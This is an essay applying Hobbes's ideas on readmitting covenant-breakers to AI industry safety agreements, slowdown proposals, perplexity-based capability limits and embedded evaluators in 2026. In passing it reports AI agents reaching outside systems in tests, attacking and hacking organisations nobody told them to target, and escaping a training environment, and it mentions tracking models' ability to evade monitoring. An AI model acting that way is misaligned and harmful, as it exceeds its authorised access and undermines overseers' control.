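Four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, Dario Amodei signed a safety agreement at the White House alongside executives from five other companies. Hobbes says that a society formed for peace and defence can receive a covenant-breaker only "by the error of them that receive him". Read literally, this claim is about occasions like the White House signing. A developer's rivals might form such a society with it if each of them fears what the others will build, but its investors and customers do not.

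### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the founders' announcement, a member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work, which is mostly doing research and sharing information.

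A forum that applied the second condition strictly could turn away a company that had gone back on a safety pledge. There is no public record of the Forum refusing or removing anyone for this, though it may have done so privately. xAI's absence from those six members is not evidence of a refusal unless xAI applied. Four of the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) have since weakened their pause commitments, and expelling them would have left Amazon and Microsoft in a forum without most of the frontier developers.

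Keeping these companies was probably not an error either. A company that has rewritten its safety policy can still send its rivals an accurate warning about a security flaw, and the rivals lose little if it doesn't.

### The White House accord

Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that a company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that hears from all of these. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements.

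Past conduct kept none of the six companies out of the agreement. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and xAI had published its safety framework six months late. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other organisations. The government distrusted Anthropic as a military supplier but still wanted its signature on a list of precautions, which suggests that for governments, as for investors, a bad reputation in one area need not extend to others.

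The signatories risked very little by accepting one another. If xAI's auditors proved useless, Google's would work as well as before, and Google would have given up nothing in exchange for xAI's promise. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

### Promises to slow down

An agreement to slow down is different because each company relies on the others. If one waits three months before using a new model and its rival does not, the company that waited loses customers and perhaps its lead, which makes it the injured party in Hobbes's sense. So a company's record of broken promises to the public, which investors could overlook, ought to worry its rivals a good deal.

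By the middle of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all voiced support for a pause under certain conditions, chiefly that others paused too. Such statements are easy to make, because a promise to stop when everyone else stops requires no action until somebody can show that everyone else has stopped.

In September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a recent incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, could have happened to any developer. He proposed three steps:

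- Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did. The second step depends on those rivals and on governments, because competition law may forbid companies to agree on a pace. Subscribers have already sued over an alleged agreement of this kind. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all backed the essay's call, which is much easier than accepting a limit.

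*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set a speed limit on using AI to build better AI and create a power to slow frontier development as a whole. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. This statement resembles the pause commitment Anthropic dropped in February, except that it names no threshold and leaves the judgement entirely to Anthropic.

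Anthropic also acted before anyone else had agreed. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that cites Reuters, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is at most a quarter of what it asks of everyone. Hobbes would not object to the difference, because his second law of nature tells a man to give up only as much as others will, and a company that waited 90 days alone might make itself prey to its rivals.

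Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. If investors had seen the delay purely as an expense, the price should have fallen. But this was only one morning's trading in a volatile share, and OpenAI called for industry-wide limits the same day, which made it slightly more likely that Anthropic's rivals would slow down too.

### Limits measured by perplexity

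*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI, Altman and company president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes Altman, Brockman and OpenAI as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. They think every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

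They suggest perplexity as a measure, following an earlier proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, with lower scores for better predictions. If a model typically gives the right word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI well enough.

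Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. The evidence they offer is OpenAI's pause in training in September, which they say followed an agent's escape from its training environment and came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop after a scare, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop at a limit agreed in advance when nothing was visibly wrong and a rival was close behind.

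Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, scoring 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

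Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text worse but could be extremely capable. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

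Kaplan also objects that developers limited in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. For example, Anthropic has found evidence that flaws in its own training environments contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

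These objections matter for Hobbes's reply because an agreement can exclude cheats only if its members can recognise cheating. If the agreement measures compliance by one number that a company can quietly distort, the other members may never discover a breach. Several measures would be harder to distort all at once but would give a developer more room to argue that it had complied.

The table compares the agreements and proposals.

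| Agreement or proposal | Main promise | Condition | Who would check | Does past conduct affect entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Share research and information | Membership | The Forum | In principle |
| White House accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | None | Auditors chosen under the accord | It kept none of the six out |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators now, limits on pace later | Limits need rivals and governments | Embedded evaluators | No, every frontier developer should take part |
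| Amodei, November | A wait of 60 to 90 days, among other duties | Legislation; Anthropic starts with 14 days | Evaluators and the state | No, the law would cover everyone |
| Altman and Brockman | No passing a limit without safeguards | Agreement among developers | Not settled | No, every lab should commit |

### Pardon and security

Hobbes would readmit covenant-breakers under certain conditions. His sixth law of nature is that a man ought to pardon past offences "upon caution of the future time", meaning with security for the future, if the offenders repent and ask for pardon. He thinks that pardoning people who remain hostile brings "not peace, but fear", and that refusing people who do give security shows an unwillingness to make peace. His seventh law is that anyone who punishes should consider the good that will follow, not the size of the past wrong.

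The developers have not shown much repentance. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "surely" made many mistakes, but thinks its record vindicates its strategy. In any case, rivals cannot easily forgive a broken promise to the public, since it was not made to them. They can decide only whether to rely on the company from now on, and security against another broken promise matters more to that decision than an apology.

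Embedded evaluators are the best security available so far. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and says they have begun work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to take them from several organisations and give them about as much access as the company's own risk assessors have. They would track, among other things, how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. A secret decision to break a slowdown agreement should show up in figures like these.

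Rivals may never see the figures. Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on what was missing. This arrangement is sensible for informing the public, but in a pact among rivals, the companies that most need to see the evidence are the ones Anthropic wants to keep it from. They would have to trust the evaluator's verdict without seeing that evidence.

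Hobbes thought people in this position should submit to an arbitrator, but he ruled out anyone who would gain more from one side's victory. Such a person has taken "an unavoidable bribe", even if he means to be fair. An evaluator that would lose its access if it annoyed a developer has nearly the same conflict of interest. Drawing evaluators from several organisations helps, and would help more if the developer could not choose or dismiss them.

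Hobbes also forbids breaking an agreement over faults in a partner that were already known when it was made. A developer that signed a slowdown agreement with Anthropic therefore could not later leave it by citing the 2023 pause commitment, and would need a new breach to justify leaving. This rule is stricter than it sounds, because developers have repeatedly justified weaker pledges by saying they could not rely on their rivals to be careful. A developer that wants better security should ask for it before signing, because a pact that everyone could leave for a reason known at the start would bind nobody.

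### A member nobody can do without

In *Leviathan*, confederates can make themselves safer by expelling a man, who then perishes. But AI developers that excluded the market leader from a slowdown would be less safe, because the leader would carry on at full speed and the rest would soon feel they had to follow, which might end the agreement.

Suppose you gain 4 from a pact if a certain rival joins and keeps to it, and lose 6 if he joins and cheats. If c is the chance that he cheats, admitting him is worth 4 − 10c to you on average.

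| | You should admit him if his chance of cheating is below |
|---|---|
| The pact is worth 3 without him | 10% |
| The pact is worth nothing without him | 40% |
| The pact is worth nothing without him, and evaluators catch cheating early enough to cut your loss to 1 | 80% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Developers can be choosy about admitting an ordinary member to an agreement, but they must take a considerable risk on an indispensable one. Good verification makes that risk much easier to accept. Admitting a known promise-breaker can therefore be reasonable, and Hobbes was wrong if he thought it must always be an error. It is an error when the other developers rely on the promise-breaker without security that they could have had.

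By this test, the companies made no serious mistake in admitting one another to the Forum or the White House accord, because they risked so little on either. It would be a mistake to accept Altman and Brockman's proposal as it stands, because a company that held back would depend on rivals nobody was checking. If every developer had evaluators inside it, the proposal would look much more like the pardon Hobbes recommends. Necessity explains why nobody proposes leaving out a large developer with a poor record, but not why the members should ask so little of it.

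Developers that an agreement can't do without can still be penalised for bad behaviour in other ways, such as losing recruits. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company. It may improve the behaviour of a rival that wants to hire the same people, but it is a slow response to one that has just broken a slowdown agreement.

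### Who gains from going slower

Sceptics think the proposals mainly protect the companies making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be trusted to police itself. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, preparing to sell shares and talking of a potential $30 trillion market. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, criticised Amodei from the opposite direction. He had welcomed the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", but according to Axios he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would benefit the companies they regulated.

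The sceptics can find some support in Amodei's September essay, where he writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure rivals and the government that nobody would lose by cooperating, but a leading company has the most advantage to preserve.

Whether the charge of protecting the leader is justified depends on the measure. If a leader is six months ahead and every developer has to wait 90 days after each new model, the leader stays about six months ahead. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic, unless the law exempts it. A fixed limit on capability helps the leader's rivals, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait while they catch up. OpenAI's proposal is therefore harder to dismiss as a way of protecting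 the leader, at least until the leader, which has the most safety researchers, becomes the first to prove that it may continue.

A measure that serves the incumbents can also make everyone safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, a 90-day wait is too short, whoever profits from it.

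Karpf's question about who should set the pace has become somewhat less pressing since September, because Amodei now asks for legislation. A law would also bind a developer whether or not its rivals trusted it enough to accept it into an agreement. But the White House has so far preferred self-policing, and the accord leaves "laws or regulations" to a future date.
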